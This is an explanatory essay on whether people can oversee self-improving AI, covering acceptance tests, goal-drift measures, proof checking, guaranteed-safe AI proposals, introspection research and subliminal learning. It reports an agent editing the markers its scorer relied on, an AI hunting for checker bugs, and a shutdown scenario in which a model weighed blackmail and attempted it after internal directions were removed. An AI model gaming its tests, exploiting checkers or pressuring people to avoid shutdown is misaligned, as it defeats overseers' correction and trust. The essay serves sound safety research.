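They tried the method on a numerical problem where they could calculate the true value of every change, with 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each. When the system adopted any change that passed a quick screening, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one that was not an improvement. With the statistical test, none did, and the final success rate rose slightly, from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the test required nearly nine times as many comparisons. A plain 5% threshold on every test did just as well with somewhat less work. In simulations with weaker effects, the stricter method made fewer mistakes than the plain threshold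 but also ended with lower performance. Nearly all the mistakes it avoided were changes that made no difference.

Wu and colleagues also tested two successive changes to an image classifier. The first raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on fresh draws, and the system adopted it. The second scored 0.4 points higher during development, but the gain disappeared on fresh draws, so the system rejected it. The test shows that the procedure runs, but two decisions are too few to show how it would perform over a long series.

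Chen and colleagues describe another acceptance test, REUSE, in their census. In its developers' experiments, REUSE cut the share of mistaken acceptances from as much as 20.7% to zero.

Such guarantees apply only to the average score on a chosen test, so they don't limit rare disasters. Wu and colleagues also state that their method can't repair a badly chosen objective. The faster key collector would pass at any threshold, because its score on the test really is higher. The guarantees also hold only if the system can't rewrite the test or the program that applies it.

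Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, try to measure the drift itself. They ran a small language model through up to 20 improvement cycles on each of 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful answering. Their "Goal Drift Index" combined changes in the outputs' meaning (weighted 0.38), statistical distribution (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). They set these weights using examples that people had judged for drift. They stopped a task if the index passed a threshold, which averaged 0.44, or if the model broke every constraint in a cycle.

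| Tasks | Quality before | Quality after | Average drift | Broken constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthful answering | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Just over half of the constraint violations were fabrications. Truthfulness improved least and drifted most, which suggests it is harder to improve safely than skills with clear right answers.

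Despite its name, the index measures changes in outputs, which are only loosely related to goals. It will register drift when a model learns a better way to lay out a proof, even if the model's goals stay the same. It may also miss a change in goals for as long as the new goals call for the same answers. An index like this can help people decide where to look, but a low reading is weak evidence that the goals are intact.

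### When people and the machine share the same ignorance

If a system improves purely by trial, it has no explanation of its improvements that people lack. If asked why a change worked, it would guess from the same scores and logs that people can see. Pope's translators might still help people read what a network represents, but the machine would have no explanation of the change for them to translate. This removes one danger in AI 2027, where Agent-4 understands its successor's design and uses that advantage to mislead its overseers.

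Selecting rewrites by score also removes a safeguard. In the original argument, a system that cares about its goals has its own reason to reject a rewrite that might corrupt them. The agents in a DGM don't choose which of their successors survive, so even an agent that did care about its goals couldn't protect them by rejecting a rewrite. The view therefore describes a different kind of system, in which the loop keeps whatever scores well and no agent inside it checks the goals, but doesn't refute the argument for checkability.

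People keep one advantage, the choice of tests. Neither the DGM's agents nor the hyperagents in the main experiments could alter the benchmarks or the rules for selecting parents. Overseers can hold back some tests, add new ones when they think of a way a system might fail, and return to an earlier agent in the archive. All of this depends on the system being unable to interfere with the tests. Agent 114 couldn't see the code that scored it, but it could edit the markers that the code relied on. In preliminary experiments, Zhang and colleagues have also let hyperagents change how the loop selects parents.

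The shared ignorance might not last. If understanding its own design helped a system score better, selection would favour systems with that understanding, and trial and error could eventually produce one that understood its design better than people do. The hyperagents' notes are a small step in that direction, although for now people can read them too.

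## The view that people can check what they cannot read

People can read the hyperagents' notes for now, but they may lose that ability as such systems grow. On the fourth view, people could still oversee the systems by checking each rewrite, as Swords and Davis checked the bit count. The overseers would state the requirements for a successor, the AI would supply evidence that its successor meets them, and a simple program that people trust would check the evidence.

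### Why checking can be cheap

Checking only helps if it takes much less work than designing. A standard example of such a check is the test for matrix multiplication that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977.

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices A and B in the ordinary way takes about a billion multiplications, because the product has a million entries and each is a sum of 1,000 products. Suppose somebody else has done this work and hands over a matrix C, claiming that it equals A times B. Freivalds' test picks a random list *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones and checks whether

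A(B*r*) = C*r*

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes a million multiplications. The test does this three times, for B, A and C, so one check takes about 3 million. The two sides always agree if C is right, and they disagree at least half the time if C is wrong anywhere.

A 2-by-2 case is small enough for us to try every list. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the claimed product C has 51 in place of 50.

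| *r* | A(B*r*) | C*r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

The same thing happens at any size. Suppose an entry in C is wrong, and every number in *r* is fixed except the one that multiplies that entry. Switching that number from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two sides by the size of the error, so the gap is nonzero for at least one of the two values, which exposes the mistake. A wrong C has at most a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing 20 checks, each with a fresh list. Those checks take about 60 million multiplications, or 6% of the work of recomputing the product.

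This guarantee is much stronger than one from ordinary testing, which depends on how closely the test cases resemble the real ones. The uncertainty comes only from the checker's random choices, so the limit holds for every wrong C, including one designed to pass. However, the producer must not be able to predict *r*, or it could prepare a wrong C that passes. An AI's overseers would have to keep both the random numbers and the checking program out of its reach, because agent 114 showed that hiding the check isn't enough.

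### Proofs that come with the program

Freivalds' test works for one kind of calculation, matrix multiplication. Proofs can let people check many other properties, provided that someone can state the property exactly.

The computer scientist George Necula developed this idea in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), building on earlier work with Peter Lee. His problem was how a computer could safely run a program from a stranger:

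1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. For example, a program that filters network traffic may read each packet of data but may write only to its own scratch memory.
2. The producer writes the program and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's computer works out, from the program and the policy, the exact statement that needs proof.
4. A small checker confirms that the attached proof establishes that statement.

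The recipient doesn't need to know who wrote the program or how it works. If someone tampers with it on the way, the third step will usually produce a different statement and the old proof will fail. If the proof is still valid, the altered program obeys the policy too. Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters written in low-level machine instructions. Producing the proofs was the hard part, but checking one took only 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter could then run without further safety checks.

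Lean works in a similar way, with theorems in place of safety policies. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a finished proof, whether a mathematician or a language model wrote it. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which no person reviewed any of the mathematical proofs. People had to check only whether a proof passed and whether its statement was the intended one. The project also designed hardware, which needed a chain of three checkers, each built by a different AI agent. Those checkers gave conflicting results twice before the project reconciled them.

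Even a small checker can contain mistakes. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau and colleagues, 2020) reports that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, an older proof assistant. An AI that wanted a false proof accepted might look for such a bug. Running several independently written checkers on the same proof would make this harder, since the AI would need a flaw in each.

For a long time the main practical objection was the labour that machine-checked proofs required. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that proving the correctness of seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, had taken about 20 person-years. Language models have since taken over much of this labour. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), AI agents wrote all the Lean code for a proof from quantum complexity theory. Human supervisors set objectives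 and resolved discrepancies with the original paper. They and one of that paper's authors audited the result by reading the main theorem and every definition it rests on.

### Proposals to do this with AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that people control powerful AI by requiring proofs of this kind. An AI might be far better than people at finding proofs, but a sound checker would still reject any invalid one. The AI could therefore write both a program and the proof that the program is safe, and people could use the program without understanding either. A Gödel machine also requires proofs, but it checks them itself, whereas in this proposal people control the checker.

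Neural networks don't fit this scheme easily, so Tegmark and Omohundro suggested treating them as a source of discoveries. Automated tools would work out the algorithm a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. People would then run the code, with its proof, instead of the network.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) lists three requirements for a guarantee about an AI's effects. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a probability, such as an upper limit on the chance of a specified harm.

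A warehouse robot illustrates how the world model, specification and proof fit together. Suppose that in the world model the robot moves at up to 1 metre per second and stops within half a second of braking, and people move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. The specification requires that the robot never be moving when it touches someone. In half a second the robot and a person can close a gap of at most 1.5 metres, so a robot that brakes whenever anyone comes that close meets the specification. The proof doesn't require predicting what anyone will do, but it doesn't cover someone who runs at 5 metres per second.

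The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme along these lines led by David Dalrymple. In its plan, an AI would design something like a control system for a power grid, and a "gatekeeper" would verify the design before anyone used it.

Work on the networks themselves has so far dealt with very small ones. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud and colleagues, 2024), from Tegmark's group, trained networks on 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers, and automatically turned the solutions to 32 of them into Python code. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) proved minimum accuracies for tiny transformers trained to pick out the largest of a few numbers. Running a network on every possible input always proves such a result, but would take far too long for a large network.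 The shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the network worked.

That finding complicates the fourth view. People may be able to check a proof about a network without understanding the network, but finding a proof short enough to check apparently requires that understanding. The AI could find the proof itself, so people might still not need to understand the network. But the AI would then have to be quite legible to itself, and a system that improves purely by trial and error isn't.

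### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematics suits this kind of oversight because a theorem's statement is about as exact as a specification can be. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Even specialists could not understand some of the texts. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have binned it as a journal editor.

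About 42% of the main results came with a Lean formalization, according to OpenAI repository figures cited in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Readers had only the text for the others, and OpenAI warned that some of these might contain errors.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. A reader can easily miss a wrong sign in a long text, but a proof checker would normally reject it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

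OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to correcting an outdated citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean verification. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

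Other AI systems can review the unformalized texts, though less reliably than Lean checks a formal proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of them. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. An early draft of a number theory proof also passed twelve rounds of review by leading AI models before OSVerify found an error.

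*What the Machine Invented* (2026) surveys 38 of the families and labels 19 as having their headline result formalized, but cautions that these labels don't mean the code compiles, so a label alone doesn't show that a proof has been checked. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 of OpenAI's projects and compared their proofs with those in mathlib, Lean's main library. Mathematicians usually state an intermediate result so they can prove it once and reuse it, which shortens the whole proof. In OpenAI's projects, 40% of the proofs were longer with their intermediate results than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib. Such intermediate results make a proof harder to read, but Lean's kernel can still check it.

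A certificate is also useful only to people who have it. In late October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. According to Inc. Russia, it published the text and the Lean code at once because the three specialists reviewing the result had asked it to. OpenAI also announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in Hindustan Times, reports that the company is withholding that proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

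### What people still have to read

*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that Lean's kernel "only checks proofs, not statements". One of OpenAI's manuscripts concerns a two-dimensional geometric structure, but its formal version doesn't require the structure to be two-dimensional. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) points out this mismatch, and OpenAI's documentation acknowledges it. A correct proof of the formal version may therefore not prove the theorem in the manuscript.

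Even careful people make mistakes in formal statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team translated 50 published theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI audits then found that the team had made mistakes in 11 of them, and that seven other theorems lacked an assumption in the published version and were false as written. After the corrections, the best automated prover proved 40 of the 50 statements, so a machine could usually supply the proof for these theorems once the statement was right.

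Reading the statements is still far less work than reading the proofs. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured an AI laboratory's release of ten Lean proof modules and found 379 times as much text in the proofs as in the statements. One contested statement ran to 223 lines, which would take the right reader an afternoon. But the release's 38 theorem statements depended on 218 definitions written for the release, and the reader has to compare each one with its standard meaning. A single bad definition can make a theorem worthless. If someone defined "prime" so that no number qualified, Lean would accept a proof that every prime is even.

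Software can narrow the search for such mistakes. The main theorem of a Lean project on Brownian motion depends on 227 items, and a tool selects 14 of them for a person to check.

A valid certificate also doesn't show that the explanation accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 with a false proof, which factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked for the same argument in Lean, and the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, but the original argument was still wrong.

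Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In one step, the paper claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

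A self-improving AI might likewise deliver a verified successor with a clear account of how the successor works, but the verification would not show that the account was true. *Unit* (2026) proposes writing formal proofs so that each named idea and step in the text has a counterpart in the code. People could then compare the text and the code piece by piece, but they would still have to judge for themselves whether the pieces matched.

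### Stating that a successor keeps its goals

Mathematicians mostly agree on what their terms mean, so they can at least correct a bad statement once they notice it. For "the successor keeps these goals", nobody has a formal statement to correct. The obvious candidates all fall short:

| Statement to prove | Why it falls short |
|---|---|
| The successor contains the same goal code as its parent | It may not act on that code, and a neural network has no such code |
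| The successor always does what its parent would do | This rules out any improvement in its decisions |
| The successor's actions score at least as well as its parent's by utility function U | Someone has to write down U and a model of the world to score the actions in |
| The successor never does certain listed things | The list can be exact, but it leaves the goals out |

Researchers have proved exact statements about networks with learned weights, so learned weights are only part of the difficulty. *Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, such as that a network never gives the output "clear" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers can state this property exactly because the network's inputs are quantities such as distance and speed. A language model's input is text, and nobody can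 write an exact rule for which texts would lead it to deceive someone.

A better world model can also leave an old goal without a clear meaning. Peter de Blanc described this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Suppose an AI's goal is to store whatever is hottest, stated in terms of the folk theory of heat. Its successor knows that temperature and heat energy are different, so it has to decide whether "hottest" means a cup of boiling water or a warm bath. The parent can't give the right answer in advance if it doesn't know the distinction. Self-improvement is partly meant to improve the world model, so this problem would probably recur.

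Andrew Dickson made the broader case against these proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as the model behind it is accurate. The gravest threats involve systems, such as human bodies and societies, that researchers can't model in enough detail. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, they would need to know what it could do inside a living person. A proof about a physical device holds only while the device matches its description, so somebody has to keep inspecting it. Dickson also doubted that AI would remove these obstacles in time to help.

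Experience with ordinary software supports part of this. Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three distributed systems that came with proofs of correctness and found 16 bugs, which came from false assumptions about things outside the verified parts.

Defenders reply that a world model can be useful without being complete. The warehouse robot's model leaves open, by design, where people will go, which makes the proof more reliable. *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argues that the guarantees are meant to be relative to a stated model, and that specifying a limited task does not require formalizing all human values. Engineers already certify bridges and aircraft in roughly this way.

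That is a good reply for the robot and perhaps for the power grid, where people can list the harms and put limits on the physics. It works less well for self-improvement. In Dalrymple's programme, the AI produces a control system with a fixed job, and people don't need to understand the network that designed it. When the product is a more capable successor with open-ended abilities, nobody can list everything it might do. Dickson's objection applies fully there, since a successor that talks to people would need a model of how they respond.

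Overseers might still be able to prove narrower claims, such as that a successor's software can't alter the checker, reach the network or start copies of itself, assuming that the hardware behaves as described. These claims are about computer systems that people designed and don't depend on how the successor's weights work. Such proofs would limit the damage from a successor with the wrong goals, but overseers still wouldn't know which goals it had.

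On the fourth view, therefore, people need to be able to read the specification rather than the code. In mathematics this leaves them much less to read, because statements are much shorter than proofs. But an AI's goals may not have a short statement if human values are extremely complicated, as Yudkowsky and colleagues thought. If the AI understood its goals better than people did, it might have to write the specification itself. People would then need to understand every concept in the specification to judge whether they could accept the goals it described.

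## How far present models can read themselves, and in whose terms

An AI could write that specification only if it could read its own goals, and it is unclear how much of themselves present models can read. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by asking language models about their internal states and computations and comparing the answers with measurements. These experiments tested simpler abilities that a system would need to verify a rewrite of itself or determine whether a successor would share its goals, but none had a system attempt either task.

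### Planting a concept and asking about it

A model's descriptions of its own thoughts are weak evidence of what is happening inside it. Its training text is full of people describing their thoughts, so it can produce a convincing description unrelated to its own internal state. To test whether a description depends on an internal state, researchers have to change the state and see whether the description changes too.

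Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models:

1. He gave a model the prompt "Tell me about dust" and recorded its hidden state just before it answered. He then subtracted the average for the same prompt with other words, which left a pattern of numbers representing "dust".
2. In a new conversation, he told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one.
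3. While the model read the question and answered it, he added the dust pattern to its hidden state at one layer.

An answer counted as a success only if the model reported a planted thought before writing the word for it, and then named the right concept. The order mattered because a model that had already written "dust" could have found the answer by reading its own text. Claude Opus 4.1, which did best along with Opus 4, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to detect anything.

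To test whether the planted patterns simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey planted them while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. The number of yes answers didn't rise.

Failures were much more common than successes. In one, the model denied detecting anything after "ocean" was planted, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The pattern affected what the model wrote but not its report about itself. Stronger patterns often made the model talk about the concept without recognising that anything was wrong, or produce garbled text.

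At these rates, an overseer learns very little from a denial. Suppose 100 trials have a planted concept and 100 don't. The model names about 20 of the planted concepts, and if it denies the other 80, then 80 of its 180 denials are wrong. An AI that relied on this ability to find unwanted changes in itself would miss most of them, even under the best conditions. It would also have to know to look. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the planted concept.

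Another of his tests shows how tampering can corrupt a self-report. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. If he also planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier hidden states, it tended to accept the word as intended. The model's account of what it meant to write therefore draws on its earlier states, and anyone who can alter those states can also alter the account. Rewriting a system that checks itself by introspection could corrupt its self-reports in the same way.

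### Whether a model explains itself better than another model could

A model might describe itself well without examining its own workings, just as one economist can predict another's opinions. Researchers test for this by training a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model still answers questions about itself better, it may have privileged access, which is information about its own workings that an outside observer lacks.

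In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared models in this way on three tasks, using existing interpretability tools to get the correct answers.

- **Describing a feature.** The model receives a direction from inside the network and has to say what kind of text activates it. If the direction responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
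- **Predicting the effect of an internal change.** A model normally completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers replace some of its internal numbers with those it produces for "Rome is the capital of". The model has to predict whether its answer will change, and to what.
- **Predicting the effect of a hint.** A multiple-choice question ends with a line such as "Hint: B". The model has to predict whether its answer would change without the hint.

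| Task | Trained to explain itself | Other model, trained to explain it | Itself, without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a feature (score out of 100) | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Effect of an internal change (exactly right) | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Effect of a hint (exactly right) | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B explained itself on the first task and Qwen3-8B did so on the other two, with each serving as the other's outside observer. Training made the largest difference. Before training, Qwen said the hint mattered in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it mattered in about half.

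The advantage of self-explanation seems to come from sharing an internal format rather than from being the same model. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, described that model's features just as well as the model itself did, with a score of 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9. After Li and colleagues trained a converter between the 70B and 8B models' formats, the 70B model's score rose to 74.1.

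A self-improving AI might therefore read a lightly modified successor nearly as well as it reads itself, much as the translators trained on LLaMA also worked on Vicuna. It would lose this advantage when the successor's format changed, which is likely in the larger rewrites that most need checking. Li and colleagues didn't test whether a weaker model could explain a more capable one.

The trained models also learned to give the answers that human-built tools had already found. That makes their explanations readable, but it doesn't show that a model can report anything about itself that those tools would miss.

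Later results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave models explanations of another model's behavior and had them predict how it would behave. The model's own explanations helped more than those written by models from other families, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from the model having seen its own chain of thought, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce a chain of thought before answering.

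*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on claims about how changing a prompt would affect each model's behaviour. Both became much better at judging claims about themselves, but in each case the other model did equally well after training on the same data. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues asked models to estimate sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The models did no better on their own temperature than on other models'.

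Li and colleagues also found a wide gap on the hint task, which concerns behaviour, so models' advantage isn't limited to questions about their internals. For now, whether a model has privileged access to itself seems to depend on the question and the training method, and a model that needed to verify its successor couldn't assume it had such access.

Li and colleagues warn that better self-explanation might also help a model deceive people, and they advise checking such explanations by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

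### A space of unspoken words

These experiments ask models to answer in words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead looked for words in models' internal representations. Working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found a small set of internal patterns, each tied to a word, that the model uses both to report and to reason.

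The name comes from global workspace theory, which holds that most of the brain's processing happens in separate specialised systems, and that a person becomes aware of something when it enters a shared space that all those systems can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who doesn't notice their brain adjusting their posture but can describe an image that comes to mind. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

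Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, is a relative of the logit lens that allows for differences in format between layers. It first measures what the hidden state at each layer tends to make the model say later:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

JLens(hₗ) = LayerNorm[Jₗhₗ] W

The fraction is how much the final hidden state changes when the state at layer *l* changes slightly. The researchers measured this for the current word and all later words, and averaged it over 1,000 prompts. If Jₗ left the hidden state unchanged, the J-lens would be the logit lens.

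Averaging across prompts separates a general tendency to say a word from effects specific to one prompt. Suppose that raising one number in the hidden state increases the later score for "orange" by 1, 2 and 3 points in three different prompts, an average of 2. Raising a second number increases the score by 4 in one prompt, lowers it by 4 in another and doesn't change it in the third, an average of 0. The lens links "orange" only to the first number, whose effect is consistent.

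This gives every word in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Usually only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. The J-space consists of the states that a few of these directions can form together.

The lens can show steps that the model never writes down. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the readout first, then 42 several layers later, and 49 near the end. When researchers told a model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven".

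Swapping one word's direction for another's can also change the model's answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

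The lens's design doesn't guarantee that the word-like part of a representation has most of the effect on the model's answer, even if a lens made of words will always find words. To test whether it does, Gurnee and colleagues built patterns for concepts like "spider" by a different method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the pattern's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as expected on 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed, so most of that effect also passed through the J-space.

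This is the best evidence so far for Pope's idea that the parts of a network share a format that people can read. The model's components also amplify J-space directions much more strongly than most others, as one would expect of a widely shared format.

### What lies outside the space

The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity. A great deal of useful computation happens outside it, but this figure doesn't mean that 90% of the computation is unreadable, because variance measures how much the activity varies, not how much it matters.

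In one experiment, a model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish. Whatever keeps the model writing in the right language therefore doesn't rely on the word that people can read in its J-space.

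Sometimes the lens shows no word for what a model is tracking. A model has to keep track of a line's length to know where to break it, but no numbers appear in the lens until someone asks how long the line is.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position across a range of layers. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions that need an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero. The model could still judge whether a review was positive and find answers in a text about as well as before.

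The model's reports about itself seem to have much the same limits as people's readings with the lens. The researchers ran an easier version of Lindsey's test, in which they started the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought. When they planted the part of a concept that lies inside the J-space, the model usually named the concept. It rarely did so when they planted the part outside, even at several times the strength. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. When the researchers disabled the 1% of heads that best relay J-space content, the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling random heads didn't lower it.

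So far, there is little sign that models understand themselves in terms people can't follow. A model's reports draw on a format made of words, and it seems to have little to report about the rest of what happens inside it. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, point to earlier work in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers bore little relation to how it had actually added them (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues).

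That conclusion has a serious weakness, because all these tests measure self-knowledge by what a model says. Lindsey notes that a system could introspect without putting the result into words. If a model could use facts about itself but not express them, his experiment and the J-lens would probably both miss them.

### What a reviewer could do with the lens

The J-lens can reveal considerations that a model leaves out of its answer. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an AI assistant that learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" before the model had written anything. It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised the test. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 after the researchers removed the directions for such words.

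This would give someone reviewing a rewrite valuable evidence about what a successor might do when it didn't think it was being tested. It would still fall well short of a check on the successor's goals, partly because the lens gives only a list of words. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without showing how the model connects them. A concept that needs two words, such as "prompt injection", appears as separate pieces, and a concept with no name may be spread across many words or not show up clearly at all. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't make sense of some readouts and don't know whether these are noise or content they fail to recognise.

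They also warn that a harmful habit could become automatic enough to bypass the space, as line-breaking does. A reviewer who saw nothing alarming in the lens couldn't rule out such a habit.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the paper's main claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. In the external commentary, he calls the evidence for some kind of internal working memory overwhelming, but he isn't convinced of all the finer details. He expects the J-lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses, and says it will produce many false alarms and may miss important things.

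The workspace also may not remain verbal in a very different system. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it is made of words because a language model can act only by producing words. If so, they predict, a model that also generates images might develop a visual part of its workspace. A self-improving AI that acted mainly by controlling machines or editing weights might similarly have less use for a verbal workspace.

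### Traits that pass through numbers

Information can also affect a model without being readable in the text that carries it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case of this that they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats.
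2. The teacher does an unrelated task, such as continuing sequences of numbers.
3. The researchers train a "student" model on the teacher's answers.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

A student model sometimes comes to prefer cats after training on data that never mentions them, such as strings like "845, 778, 982". According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

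The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model. A toy example shows why that could matter. A model's score for writing "7" is 2*w* and its score for "cat" is 3*w*, where *w* is a weight that starts at 1. A change that increases the teacher's preference for cats raises *w* to 1.2, which also raises the score for "7" from 2 to 2.4. A student with the same structure is then trained to match the 2.4. If *w* is the only weight it can change, *w* must rise to 1.2, which raises the student's score for "cat" from 3 to 3.6. In a student with a different structure, separate weights might control "7" and "cat", and learning the numbers would leave its score for "cat" unchanged.

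*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) gives some evidence that the signal depends on details of the weights rather than on meaning. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model.

The student doesn't have to decode the numbers or recognise anything about cats in them, because training on them changes its weights directly. The basic experiment doesn't require the teacher to be able to recognise anything about cats in them either, and a person might not find anything by reading them more carefully.

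A self-improving AI that trains its successor on its own output could therefore pass on traits that neither people nor the AI had found in the data, if the two start from the same weights. This could help preserve goals, since Salib's paperclip maker might pass on its love of bending metal without first locating it among its weights. It could equally pass on a flaw that an inspection of the data had missed.

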